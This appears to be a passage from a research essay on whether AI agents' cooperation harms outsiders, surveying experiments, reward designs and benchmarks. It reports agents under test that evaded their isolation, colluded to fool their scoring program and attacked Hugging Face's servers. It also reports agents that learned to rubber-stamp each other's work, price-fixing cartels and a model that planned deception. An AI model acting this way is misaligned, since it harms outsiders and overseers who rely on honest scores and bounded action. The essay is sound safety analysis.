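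Competition with another group may also encourage cooperation within a team, as in some models of human evolution. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested a theory that rivalry increases cooperation most when the same individuals also meet repeatedly. They ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma using small open models. In one condition there were no teams, and every player met every other and tried to maximise its own score. In another, there were two teams of three, and players met only members of the rival team and tried to maximise their team's score. The combined condition kept the teams, but every player met every other and was told to maximise both its own score and its team's. The table gives the share of cooperative moves.

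| Model | Repeated meetings, no teams | Matches against the rival team only | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, and the increase came mainly from matches between teammates. Cogito cooperated most when it met only rivals, and it treated teammates and opponents similarly. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of play, so Tonini and Galke suspect that it did not understand the game well enough to act strategically.

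The increase may be due to the instructions rather than to rivalry. If both players in a round cooperate, each earns 3 points. If neither does, each earns 1, and if only one does, it earns nothing and the other earns 5. Two teammates therefore earn a combined 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. A player trying to maximise its team's score should always cooperate with a teammate, whether or not another team exists. Only the combined condition included matches between teammates (6 of its 15). Isolating the effect of rivalry would have required a condition in which teams had no rivals.

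Tonini and Galke emphasise the first round of each match, when players did not know whom they faced. Cooperation in that round was also highest in the combined condition for Qwen3 (39%, against 27% and 26%) and Phi-4 (43%, against 29% in both others). Two of each player's five opponents in that condition were teammates, so an unknown opponent had a 40% chance of being a teammate, compared with no chance when only rivals met. Players may therefore have cooperated in the first round to avoid cheating a teammate by mistake, rather than out of goodwill towards strangers.

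### The attack on Hugging Face

The outsiders in all these experiments existed only in the agents' instructions. The July 2026 attack that Rose and colleagues discuss harmed a real outsider, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined over a thousand transcripts for evidence of what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

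OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and in less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together to find a way to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to find out how that program worked. They gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's servers. The investigation did not cover how much damage this did.

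Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, in order to produce information for what they called the "collective". Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure. The recruiters often looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told some that the scoring program would reject their results anyway. An agent in that position gives up very little, even if it appears to sacrifice itself for the group. If the helper loses 0.1 instead of 1 when a partner gains 3, a partner weight of just over 0.03 is enough to make helping worthwhile.

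The agents' reasoning showed both selfish and unselfish motives for joining the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the same title, reports that the most common motive was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scoring program. Other agents wanted solutions to their own tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack quickly joined it. Conformity of the kind Chen describes may have contributed, since most of the other agents they encountered were already taking part.

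The agents attacked Hugging Face to get information they thought it held. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, so ignorance does not explain it, and the investigators did not describe any wish to hurt the company. This behaviour fits an outsider weight of zero, or a positive weight too small to stop them. But this interpretation relies on what the agents wrote, and written reasoning can leave out what actually influences a choice.

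Perrault and Wilder list several possible explanations for the agents' conduct. The agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or they may have helped other instances only because those instances had similar goals. They may also have coordinated more easily because they were near-copies, without caring about each other. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol do little to distinguish these explanations, because that model accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that Perrault and Wilder did not test.

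The explanations make different predictions when the agents' interests conflict. An agent that values its group as an end in itself should keep helping a copy whose success would lower its own score, while an agent that helps because the two share a goal should stop. During the attack the agents' interests mostly coincided, since a reliable way to fool the scoring program would have helped every agent whose task was impossible.

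## How training objectives can reward harm to outsiders

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a program that scored them. OpenAI was only testing those agents, but developers also use scores to train agents. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that earned more reward, so the person who writes the reward decides whose losses can count against an action.

### How different rewards score the same act

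Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take an action that lowers its own payoff by 1, raises its partner's by 3 and lowers an outsider's by 5. If the agent's reward is its own payoff, the action earns −1 and the agent learns to avoid it. A team reward adds the partner's payoff, so the action earns 3 − 1 = 2 and the agent learns to take it more often. The team reward leaves out the outsider's payoff, so it would still be 2 if the outsider lost 50.

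If the designer also adds the outsider's payoff, multiplied by a weight w, the act earns 2 − 5w, so training discourages it only if w is above 0.4. An agent that values its partner as much as itself would also refrain from the act only if it gave the outsider a weight above 0.4, because a team reward counts both partners' payoffs in full.

Designers sometimes reward a team for beating another one. If the outsider is on the rival team and the reward is the difference between the two teams' payoffs, the act earns 2 + 5 = 7, as it would if w were −1. This rewards harm even when no insider gains from it. An agent that gives up 0.3 to make the outsider lose 5 earns 4.7. If the reward depends only on who wins, it rewards harm only when the harm could change the result. A team that is 4 points behind can win by making its rivals lose 5, but a team that is 20 points ahead gains nothing by doing so.

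Suppose the agent can also give its partner the same 3 without hurting anyone, but must give up 1.2 instead of 1 to do so.

| Reward | Harmful help | Harmless help | Harm that helps nobody | What training favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own payoff | −1 | −1.2 | −0.3 | doing nothing |
| Team's payoff | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | harmful help |
| Team's payoff plus 0.2 of the outsider's | 1 | 1.8 | −1.3 | harmless help |
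| Team's payoff minus the outsider's | 7 | 1.8 | 4.7 | harmful help |

When the harmless option is available, any outsider weight above 0.04 is enough, a tenth of the weight needed when the agent's only alternative was to do nothing. A small weight can therefore prevent a lot of needless harm, as long as the agent tries the harmless option often enough in training to learn its reward.

This arithmetic shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but a trained agent may never find that behaviour, or may learn something that only resembles it.

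### When training never affects an outsider

Many training games contain only the agents that are supposed to cooperate. The outsider's payoff is then always zero, so the weight w on it has no effect. Suppose three agents value their partners as much as themselves but have outsider weights of −1, 0 and 1. They make the same choices throughout training and earn the same reward, so training cannot favour one over another. After training, they meet a case where the act hurts an outsider. The act is worth 7 to the first agent, 2 to the second and −3 to the third, so the first two go ahead and the third refuses.

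If outsiders never appear in training, the reward does not determine whether an agent's cooperation will extend to them. In a language model, the text it learned from earlier or the instructions it receives later could determine this instead. The reward also leaves this open if outsiders appear in training but lose the same amount whatever the agent does. A designer who sees agents cooperate perfectly in such a game learns about their disposition to cooperate, but not about how they will treat outsiders.

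### Shared rewards and selection between groups

Before language models became common, researchers studied cooperation using small neural networks in simple video games. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used a population of 50 agents, which played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick too many.

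Each agent received extra reward from a second, much smaller network, which calculated it from all five players' recent earnings. The experiment evolved these reward networks by copying and altering the successful ones. When each agent had its own reward network and the network's success depended on that agent's earnings, randomly formed groups collected almost nothing in Cleanup. Groups did much better when all five players shared a reward network whose success depended on the group's total earnings. In Cleanup, this selection on group earnings produced a network that mostly rewarded an agent when other players were rewarded, without a designer choosing how much weight to give their payoffs.

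The learner here responds to its own earnings and those of the other four players. Anyone else could influence it only by changing how many apples the five collect, and the games included nobody else. Groups played in separate copies of each game, so they could not hurt one another, although their reward networks competed to be copied. If groups could have spoiled one another's harvests, this competition would probably have favoured doing so, much as conquest favours hostile groups in Choi and Bowles's model.

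A large total can also hide what happens to individual insiders. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), agents earned extra reward for coming close to a target split between their own earnings and the average earnings of the rest of their group. A selfish target gave everything to the agent, and an altruistic one gave everything to the others. The table shows averages for three kinds of population in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same.

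| Population | Total in HarvestPatch | Equality in HarvestPatch | Total in Cleanup | Equality in Cleanup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All selfish | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All fully altruistic | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mostly altruistic | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In the fully altruistic populations, most agents did the work while a few collected the apples. McKee and colleagues therefore warn that total earnings can hide high inequality.

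Rewarding a particular split can encourage harm. If an agent has earned 10, the others have earned 20 on average, and the target is an equal split, the agent can reach the target by making the others lose an average of 10. McKee and colleagues also describe competitive targets, under which an agent wants others to do badly, but they did not test these. As in the earlier experiment, they measured payoffs only for players in the game.

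### Rewarding an agent for its partner's success

Team rewards count everyone on the team, but an assistant might instead learn to serve one person. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) proposes an objective of this kind, called altruistic regret, for assistants that work with the same person for a long time. Altruistic regret measures how far the partner's reward falls short of what it could have been if the two had cooperated well.

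The calculation sets aside any Nash equilibrium that another equilibrium would improve on for both players, then uses the remaining one that is worst for the partner as the standard. If the partner would earn 3 a round at that equilibrium but earns 2 a round for ten rounds, the altruistic regret is 10. The assistant tries to minimize this number.

Çelikok and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of a two-stage strategy. The assistant first imitates people from the partner's population for long enough to learn what the partner wants. It then commits to a way of playing that lets the partner do well by responding in its own interest. The result applies to two-player games, and they trained no model.

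The partner's payoff and responses both influence such an assistant. The regret does not include the assistant's own payoff, because Çelikok and colleagues expect that outcomes that are good for the partner will usually be good for the assistant too. It also does not include outsiders' payoffs, so the act with payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 lowers the regret by 3 however much it harms anyone else.

In the paper's own motivating example, Alice leads a team at a software firm and uses an assistant that distributes work unfairly among her colleagues, who then stop telling it about their personal constraints. If Alice is the partner in the formal model, her colleagues are outsiders, and their interests count only as far as she cares about them.

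### Learning to cooperate with a partner that responds

An agent rewarded only for its own payoff can also learn to cooperate if its partner can reward or punish it later, but this is hard to train. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), language models from several families learned to play three two-player games, with each model trying to maximise its own reward. The models became greedy in all three games, although some had started out fairly cooperative.

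In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, but neither knows at first who has the higher value. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them all.

Piche and colleagues compared greedy agents, agents rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs, and agents trained by a method called Advantage Alignment. The table gives the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split.

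| First player | Second player | First player earns | Second player earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The summed reward, a team reward, produced nearly perfect cooperation between agents trained the same way. But greedy agents exploited these agents, because their training had not taught them to withhold cooperation from a partner that gave nothing in return.

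Advantage Alignment makes the weight on the partner's payoff depend on how the learner has been doing. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. Leaving aside some discounting, the method reinforces an action according to

A₁ + wA₂

where A₁ is the action's advantage to the learner, A₂ is its advantage to the partner, and w is proportional to the sum of the learner's own recent advantages. If the learner has been doing well, w is positive and it learns to help. If it has been doing badly, w is negative and it learns to make things worse for its partner. Treating the payoffs of −1 and 3 as advantages, the method reinforces the act in the example once w is above one third. The result is an agent that returns good treatment and punishes bad treatment, although two of the eight training runs still ended in greed.

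This formula includes only the learner's and the partner's payoffs. If the two did unexpectedly well by taking something from an outsider, w would rise and the method would strengthen their cooperation. This prediction follows from the formula but was not tested in the three games, none of which includes an outsider.

Piche and colleagues also mention a real case in which AI crawlers competing to collect training data overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some of them down. Cooperation among the crawlers could have helped the sites, because the crawlers needed them to keep working. But the crawlers would have had no incentive to avoid harm that left the sites running.

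Varying an agent's partners can change how readily it cooperates. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small models on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model played half its games against another learning agent and half against agents with randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which kind of partner it faced. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, or revealed who the partner was, the agents learned to defect.

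Weis and colleagues explain the result as a series of steps, each of which they tested separately. An agent that meets many unknown partners has to learn to adapt to them during the game. A partner can exploit this by steering the agent into giving more cooperation than it gets back. In their test, a new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive agent learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated.

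So these agents learned to cooperate because their partners could pressure them. The frozen agent could adapt within a game but not learn between games, and it got the worse share. An outsider that cannot respond at all has even less influence, though this could not be tested in games with only two players.

In Arslan and colleagues' markets, sellers that kept the same rival charged higher prices, whereas here agents that trained with only one other learner failed to cooperate. Varied partners may therefore strengthen or weaken cooperation, depending on the game and the learning method, but either way the reward does not include an outsider's loss.

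### Learning about people from documents

Agents can also change how they treat others without receiving a reward for it. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the language model Qwen3-32B on made-up news articles, research papers and other documents about how people use AI. Each copy's documents covered the same 1,625 situations but gave users different motives. People mostly used AI to help others in one copy's documents and to exploit others in another's. The training objective was to predict this text, so the people who wrote or selected it had the most direct influence on the learner.

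The two copies, which the researchers call prosocial and antisocial, later played a fishing game. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month double, up to that limit, so five agents that catch 10 tons each can continue indefinitely. Groups of the original model lasted the full 12 months in all five runs. When a prosocial agent replaced one member, 14 of 15 groups lasted. With an antisocial agent instead, none of the 15 groups did, and they survived 3.7 months on average. In every run, the antisocial agent privately planned in its first month to mislead the others.

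Groups made up entirely of prosocial agents, which had been trained on text about kind people, did worse than the original model, and only 6 of 15 lasted the year. Kumar and colleagues also had to give all the models extra training to follow the game's format, and some format errors remained.

The fishing game measures harm only to other players, but two other tests are more relevant to outsiders. When the models chose between a task that would benefit the user and one that would benefit a third party, the original model's preference for the user was 1.57 on the researchers' scale, while the antisocial model's was only 0.15. The smaller preference probably reflects less concern for the user rather than more concern for the third party. The antisocial model was also more willing to help with malicious requests, scoring 0.27 on a scale of assistance, compared with 0.03 for the original model.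 Such requests often have a victim outside the conversation, though the test measured how much help the model offered, not how much harm that help would have done.

The derivation implies that a team reward teaches agents to sacrifice outsiders, but none of these experiments tested this by training agents on such a reward and then measuring what outsiders lost.

### Adding outsiders to training

The most direct remedy is to include outsiders' payoffs in the reward. If every party's payoff counts in full, the act with payoffs of −1, 3 and −5 earns −3, so training discourages it. But the designer has to know who the outsiders are and what they lose. If the reward captures only half of the outsider's loss, the act earns 2 − 2.5w, where w is the weight on the outsider's payoff, and w has to exceed 0.8 instead of 0.4 for training to discourage the act.

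A weight on customers' losses that prevents a large harm may still permit smaller ones. If the sellers in the simulated two-seller market shared a team reward that included those losses, a weight of 0.6 would be enough to stop them gaining from a move all the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. But by that market's demand formula, they would still gain from a small increase above the competitive price unless the weight was about 0.9.

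Counting more parties' payoffs may also make an agent easier to exploit. Greedy partners took advantage of the agents Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards, and greedy outsiders could do the same to an agent that counted everyone's payoff. For example, an outsider could exaggerate its losses to stop an arrangement it disliked. Advantage Alignment protects the learner by making its concern for others depend on how well it is doing, but that would be a poor way to protect outsiders who have nothing to offer.

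Designers could also change who plays which role. Suppose three agents following the same policy take turns as the actor, the partner and the outsider, and designers train that policy to maximize its average payoff across the three roles. The act then earns (−1 + 3 − 5)/3 = −1 on average, so training discourages it without anyone choosing an outsider weight. Rotating only the partners would not achieve this, because an agent could learn to cooperate with every partner and still harm parties that never took a turn. Some real outsiders, such as a firm's customers, may never be able to take a turn in training.

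### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Sometimes a designer can protect outsiders with a rule instead of measuring their losses. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to follow such a rule when checking each other's work. Two agents complete ten rounds of tasks, and after each round they judge whether the other's answer is correct. An agent may approve an answer only after it has received the full record of how its partner produced it. In the main version of the game, the agents cannot send messages long enough to contain this record, so they should never approve an answer.

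At first, the untrained agents follow the rule and reject work that comes without evidence. But after each round they learn whether their verdict matched the truth, and because the partner's answer is correct about 87% of the time, an agent that follows the rule is usually told it was wrong. Within a few rounds, the agents start approving each other's work without evidence, and anyone who relies on their checks loses that protection.

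A penalty for approving incorrect work is an obvious remedy, but it has to be large. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and approving incorrect work costs a further λ. If the partner's answer is correct with probability p, approving it without evidence pays when

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

To prevent this, the penalty has to be above about 11 at p = 0.87 and above 196 at p = 0.99. As agents get better at their tasks, unchecked approvals do harm less often, so a fixed penalty eventually stops working. A designer could argue that a rarer error deserves no larger penalty and that checking may no longer be worthwhile, but people often want a check because they do not know how reliable the work is.

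Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by making an agent's reward for a verdict depend on the evidence behind it. An agent that hasn't seen the full record gets −1 for approving an answer and 0 for refusing, whether or not the answer was correct. An agent that has seen the record gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, so refusing everything is not the best policy when the record can be sent. The agents are also rewarded for solving their own tasks.

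Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B in this way on 192 six-round interactions. In ten-round tests on new sequences of tasks, the share of rounds in which both agents approved without evidence fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Task success went from 87.0% to 86.5%, a difference that could be due to chance, although the test could not rule out a drop of about 5 points. When its partner was untrained, a trained agent approved without evidence in only 8.5% of its verdicts.

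The reward for solving tasks seems to keep agents from getting worse at their own work while they are trained on how they check others. After a third of the training, agents without this reward solved 80.8% of their tasks, compared with 86.7% for agents with it and 85.8% for the untrained model. The agents without it also still colluded more.

PROVE measures harm to outsiders only indirectly. Approvals of incorrect work fell from 9.8% to 4.0% of all verdicts, but those approvals do not affect anyone's payoff in the game. The method also covers only one rule and was tested with pairs of agents. It needs a rule that states exactly what evidence a decision requires, and a check outside the agents' control that the evidence arrived. Many harms to outsiders do not fit this pattern. For instance, a rule against discussing prices would not have stopped the sellers in Arslan and colleagues' markets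 whose prices rose even when they could not see each other's prices.

### Developers' written rules

AI developers also write down how their models should treat people outside a conversation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, says that Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of those it works for. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. In the model of V, this resembles a positive outsider weight that is smaller than the weight on the people Claude represents, plus some limits that no gain can override. The constitution also says that Claude should not go along with a group of agents drifting towards something harmful, even if they are its own copies.

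Under the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, models should help developers and users and also consider benefits and harms to a broad range of stakeholders, including the general public. Considering a harm could mean giving it almost any positive weight, so this instruction leaves more to the model's judgement than a prohibition would. Later versions also state that a model may cause harm simply by following its instructions.

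Such rules can cover outsiders who never appeared in a training game, without anyone having to quantify each party's loss. But a model may not follow them when cooperation is profitable, since Claude models formed price-fixing cartels in Andon Labs' simulated businesses.

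## What cooperation benchmarks count and leave out

Researchers usually judge how cooperative an agent is by testing it on a benchmark. Developers may then choose the agent with the highest score, or train the next one to beat that score. A loss that the scoring rule leaves out affects neither decision, just as a loss left out of the reward doesn't affect training.

### Players whose payoffs do not count

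Melting Pot is a collection of simple video games for testing agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. In each scenario, the agents under test (the focal players) meet background players they have never encountered. The main score is the average payoff of the focal players. If one of two focal players gives up 1 point to give the other 3, while a background player loses 5, the score rises by 1 because it leaves out the background player's loss.

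Agapiou and colleagues left the background players out because they wanted one measure for every game, and the total payoff of all players is no use in a purely competitive game, where it is always zero. They suggest measuring the background players' average payoff separately, because it may indicate how the agents would affect people. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, made the same suggestion. But this measure is secondary, so an agent can rank first in the main ranking regardless of how it affects the background players.

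The Concordia contest of 2024 was a similar test for language models. Its 25 teams wrote programs around the same small model, Gemma 2, and the agents played through written scenarios with characters they did not know. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol in which the designers decide beforehand which strategies are cooperative, then score an agent by the proportion of players who cooperate. This avoids comparing one party's welfare with another's, but a loss to someone else need not lower the score.

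In one scenario, workers choose between striking for higher wages and going to work. Smith and colleagues describe a successful strike as "benefiting all", which must mean all the workers, since the boss pays the higher wages. The boss is also a character in the scenario, but the boss's loss does not make the strike count as any less cooperative. Smith and colleagues also found that the best agents differed from a simple comparison agent mainly in their skill at persuasion, which would also help an agent recruit firms to a cartel.

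*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 models in six games, usually with two groups of five players. In one game, each player divides ten tokens between itself, a pool for its own group and a pool for everyone. A token in the group pool becomes 2 tokens, shared within the group, and a token in the global pool becomes 1.5, shared among all ten players. The main measure for this game is how much each player gives to its group pool. A player that gives everything to the global pool therefore scores zero, the same as one that keeps everything.

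There is a case for this measure, since each player ends up with 20 tokens if everyone uses the group pool and 15 if everyone uses the global pool. But the game cannot be used to distinguish an agent that cares only about its own group from one that wants the highest total for all ten players, because both would choose the group pool. In Aaldering and Böhm's experiments on people, the shared pool created the most money, so the two kinds of agent would have chosen differently.

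Kumar and colleagues then had teams of the same models analyse data and write scientific reports. Models that took more from a common pool in one of the games wrote reports that scored lower on quality, accuracy and completeness. Models that gave more to the group pool wrote reports of higher quality that were less accurate and less complete. These links are less certain than the published intervals suggest, because the analysis treats 3,473 test conditions as separate observations although the game scores differ only between 41 models. Nobody outside the teams gained or lost anything from the reports, so the study shows at most that a model's conduct in games predicts how useful it is to its own team.

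### Losses outside the game

Other benchmarks do not simulate the outsider at all. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five language-model agents share a resource that grows back each month. One version has the same rules as the fishing game that the prosocial and antisocial models played. In another, the agents own factories on a shared river. Each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water, and the amount of clean water doubles at the end of each month, up to the river's full volume.

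The GovSim scores measure how long the resource lasts, how much the five agents get from it and how equally they share it. The factories reach the maximum efficiency score by making 50 pallets a month, which pollutes half the river every month for a year. The simulation leaves out anyone who drinks or fishes downstream. If the factories made only 25 pallets a month to leave those people cleaner water, their efficiency score would fall from 100% to 50%. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) likewise treats cooperation as achieved when the agents keep using the resource without exhausting it.

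Indifference lowers the scores when it hurts one of the five agents. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to an established group and told it to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The equality score fell from 94 to 72, and the average gain per agent fell by almost half. The same indifference by all five agents towards people downstream would not lower the scores.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, with and without arrangements that give players a reason to cooperate. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without any such arrangement. The average was 0.59 when the game was repeated, 0.70 when a mediator could play for them, and 0.80 when contracts made payments depend on each player's actions. The scale includes only the players' payoffs.

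In the original story of the traveller's dilemma, one of the four games, an outsider pays for the players' cooperation. The economist Kaushik Basu published the story in 1994. An airline has damaged identical objects belonging to two travellers and asks each separately what theirs was worth. It pays each the lower of the two claims, adding $2 for whoever claimed less and subtracting $2 for whoever claimed more. In CoopEval, players can claim from $2 to $5. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so two selfish travellers end up claiming $2, while two cooperative ones claim $5. Cooperation raises the airline's bill from $4 to $10, but CoopEval's score includes only what the travellers receive.

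Tewolde and colleagues also prove that if every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the game, mediation or contracts can make that outcome stable. Repetition can do so too if the players are likely enough to meet again. The theorem does not require the outcome to be good for anyone outside the game. In the simulated two-seller market, both sellers earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, so the theorem applies to their cartel if they choose from a fixed list that includes both prices. The lysine producers had something like a CoopEval contract, since a company that sold more than its quota had to buy the excess from the others.

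Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation may be undesirable when the cooperating agents disregard everyone else, as in collusion, and they advise caution in using their research. The warning is sensible, but a developer who looks only at the scores will not see it.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a test with no outsiders for the agents to overlook. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information and need pieces from the others to finish their tasks. Agents lose nothing by sharing, and all are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. The score is the number of tasks the group completes, as a percentage of the number completed by a program that plays perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% and OpenAI's o3 scored 17%.

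Yadav and colleagues then automated half of the exchange. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the perfect score. When a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. So o3 could do the work but often failed to share. This behaviour, which Yadav and colleagues call sabotage, may reflect indifference rather than hostility. When helping doesn't reduce an agent's own payoff, an agent that puts any positive weight on its partner's payoff has a reason to help, and one that puts no weight on it has no reason to choose either way. Small payments for sharing improved the results of models that had withheld information, as we would expect if they were indifferent.

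The test also rewards agents for sending any information that others request. That is right in this game, but outside it some information is confidential. A landlord's pricing agent would get a perfect response rate by sending competing landlords every rent they asked about, even if those rents were confidential.

| Benchmark | Parties present | Parties scored | Parties affected but uncounted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
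| Melting Pot | agents under test and background players | agents under test | background players, except in an optional second measure |
| GovSim | five agents sharing a resource | the five agents | people downstream of the factories |
| Concordia contest | agent under test and other characters | agent under test, by how many players cooperate | the boss whose workers strike |
| CoopEval | two or three players | the players | whoever pays for their gains, such as the airline |
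| Zero-cost collaboration test | ten agents | the ten agents | nobody |
| Cooperative-profiles study | two groups of five | each player, by what it gives to its own group (in the public goods game) | the other group |

### Ten episodes and two rates

An example shows how much it can matter whose payoffs a benchmark counts. Suppose a benchmark has ten episodes. In each, the agent can cooperate with a partner, which lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. In five of the episodes, cooperating also lowers an outsider's payoff by 5. A parochial agent cooperates in all ten episodes, a universal cooperator cooperates only in the five where no outsider loses, and a selfish agent never cooperates.

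| Agent | Score for insiders | Score for everyone | Cooperates when harmless | Cooperates when harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parochial | 20 | −5 | 100% | 100% |
| Universal | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The parochial agent gains a combined 2 for itself and its partner in each of ten episodes, for a total of 20, but it takes 25 from outsiders. It ranks first if the score counts only insiders and last if the score counts everyone. A developer who chose an agent by the insider score would therefore pick the only one that causes a net loss.

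Counting everyone gives a better ranking, but a single total still hides differences between agents. An agent that cooperates in three harmless episodes and two harmful ones scores 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0, the same as the selfish agent. The total also depends on how many harmful episodes the designer includes. If only one of ten episodes were harmful, the parochial agent would score 15 with everyone counted, compared with 0 for the selfish agent and 18 for the universal cooperator.

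The two rates in the last columns avoid both problems. The rate of cooperation in harmless episodes measures the agent's disposition, and the drop from that rate to the rate in harmful episodes shows how much it takes outsiders into account. The rates can also reveal hostility. The agent from the opening model with a partner weight of 0.2 and an outsider weight of −0.1 would score 10 for insiders, the same as the universal cooperator, but it would cooperate in 0% of harmless episodes and 100% of harmful ones.

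Five harmful episodes are too few for a reliable rate. An agent that does harm 20% of the time would do none in about a third of such tests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a test would need 14 harmful episodes for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The size of the loss also matters, because an agent that counted everyone equally would still cooperate if the outsider lost only 1. A test with several sizes of loss would show roughly how large a loss makes an agent stop cooperating. Because an agent may not know about a loss, a designer should run the harmful episodes with and without a clear statement of what the outsider stands to lose.

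### Tests that measure harm

FavorBench, from *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), comes close to this design. Two copies of a model work on separate tasks in the same codebase, and one sometimes needs a change that the other can make. The helper gets no reward for making it, and nobody tells it to. Choudhury and colleagues call such a change a favour when the helper makes it outside the intended procedure.

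Some tasks are traps, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service. For each trap, the researchers had confirmed that a safe change would serve the requesting agent just as well. They counted a favour as harmful only if the absent team's own tests failed after it and passed once it was undone. Across four models, 43.7% of completed favours on trap tasks harmed the absent team. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the experiment with different warm-up tasks.

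| Model | Tasks in which the helper did a favour | Favours on trap tasks that did harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67–70% | 25–50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42–60% | 52–70% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34–43% | 43–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 0–1% |

GPT-6 Luna did the most favours, but a larger share of the favours done by Gemini and DeepSeek caused harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 often found the safe change. This could be because it gave more weight to the absent team's interests or because it was more careful with code.

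By default, nobody told the agents that the absent team would lose anything, so some of the harm may come from ignorance. A further experiment with GPT-6 Luna tested this on 200 trap tasks per condition. In one condition, the researchers penalised harmful favours. In two others, agents received automatic reports of errors caused by earlier changes, either in general terms or with the exact cause. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

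| Condition | Harmful favours | Safe favours | No favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 68 | 87 | 45 |
| Penalty for harm | 34 | 107 | 59 |
| General error report | 42 | 123 | 35 |
| Report of the exact cause | 36 | 138 | 26 |

The penalty and the exact report each cut harmful favours by about half, but agents helped less often overall with the penalty and more often with the report. This suggests that ignorance caused much of the harm, since an agent with no concern for the absent team would have had little reason to change its behaviour after learning about the damage, unless it took the report as a hint that it should. In a separate condition, the researchers told agents to edit only what their own tasks required. This ended all favours, including the harmless ones, so the helper scored the same as the selfish agent on the two-rate measure.

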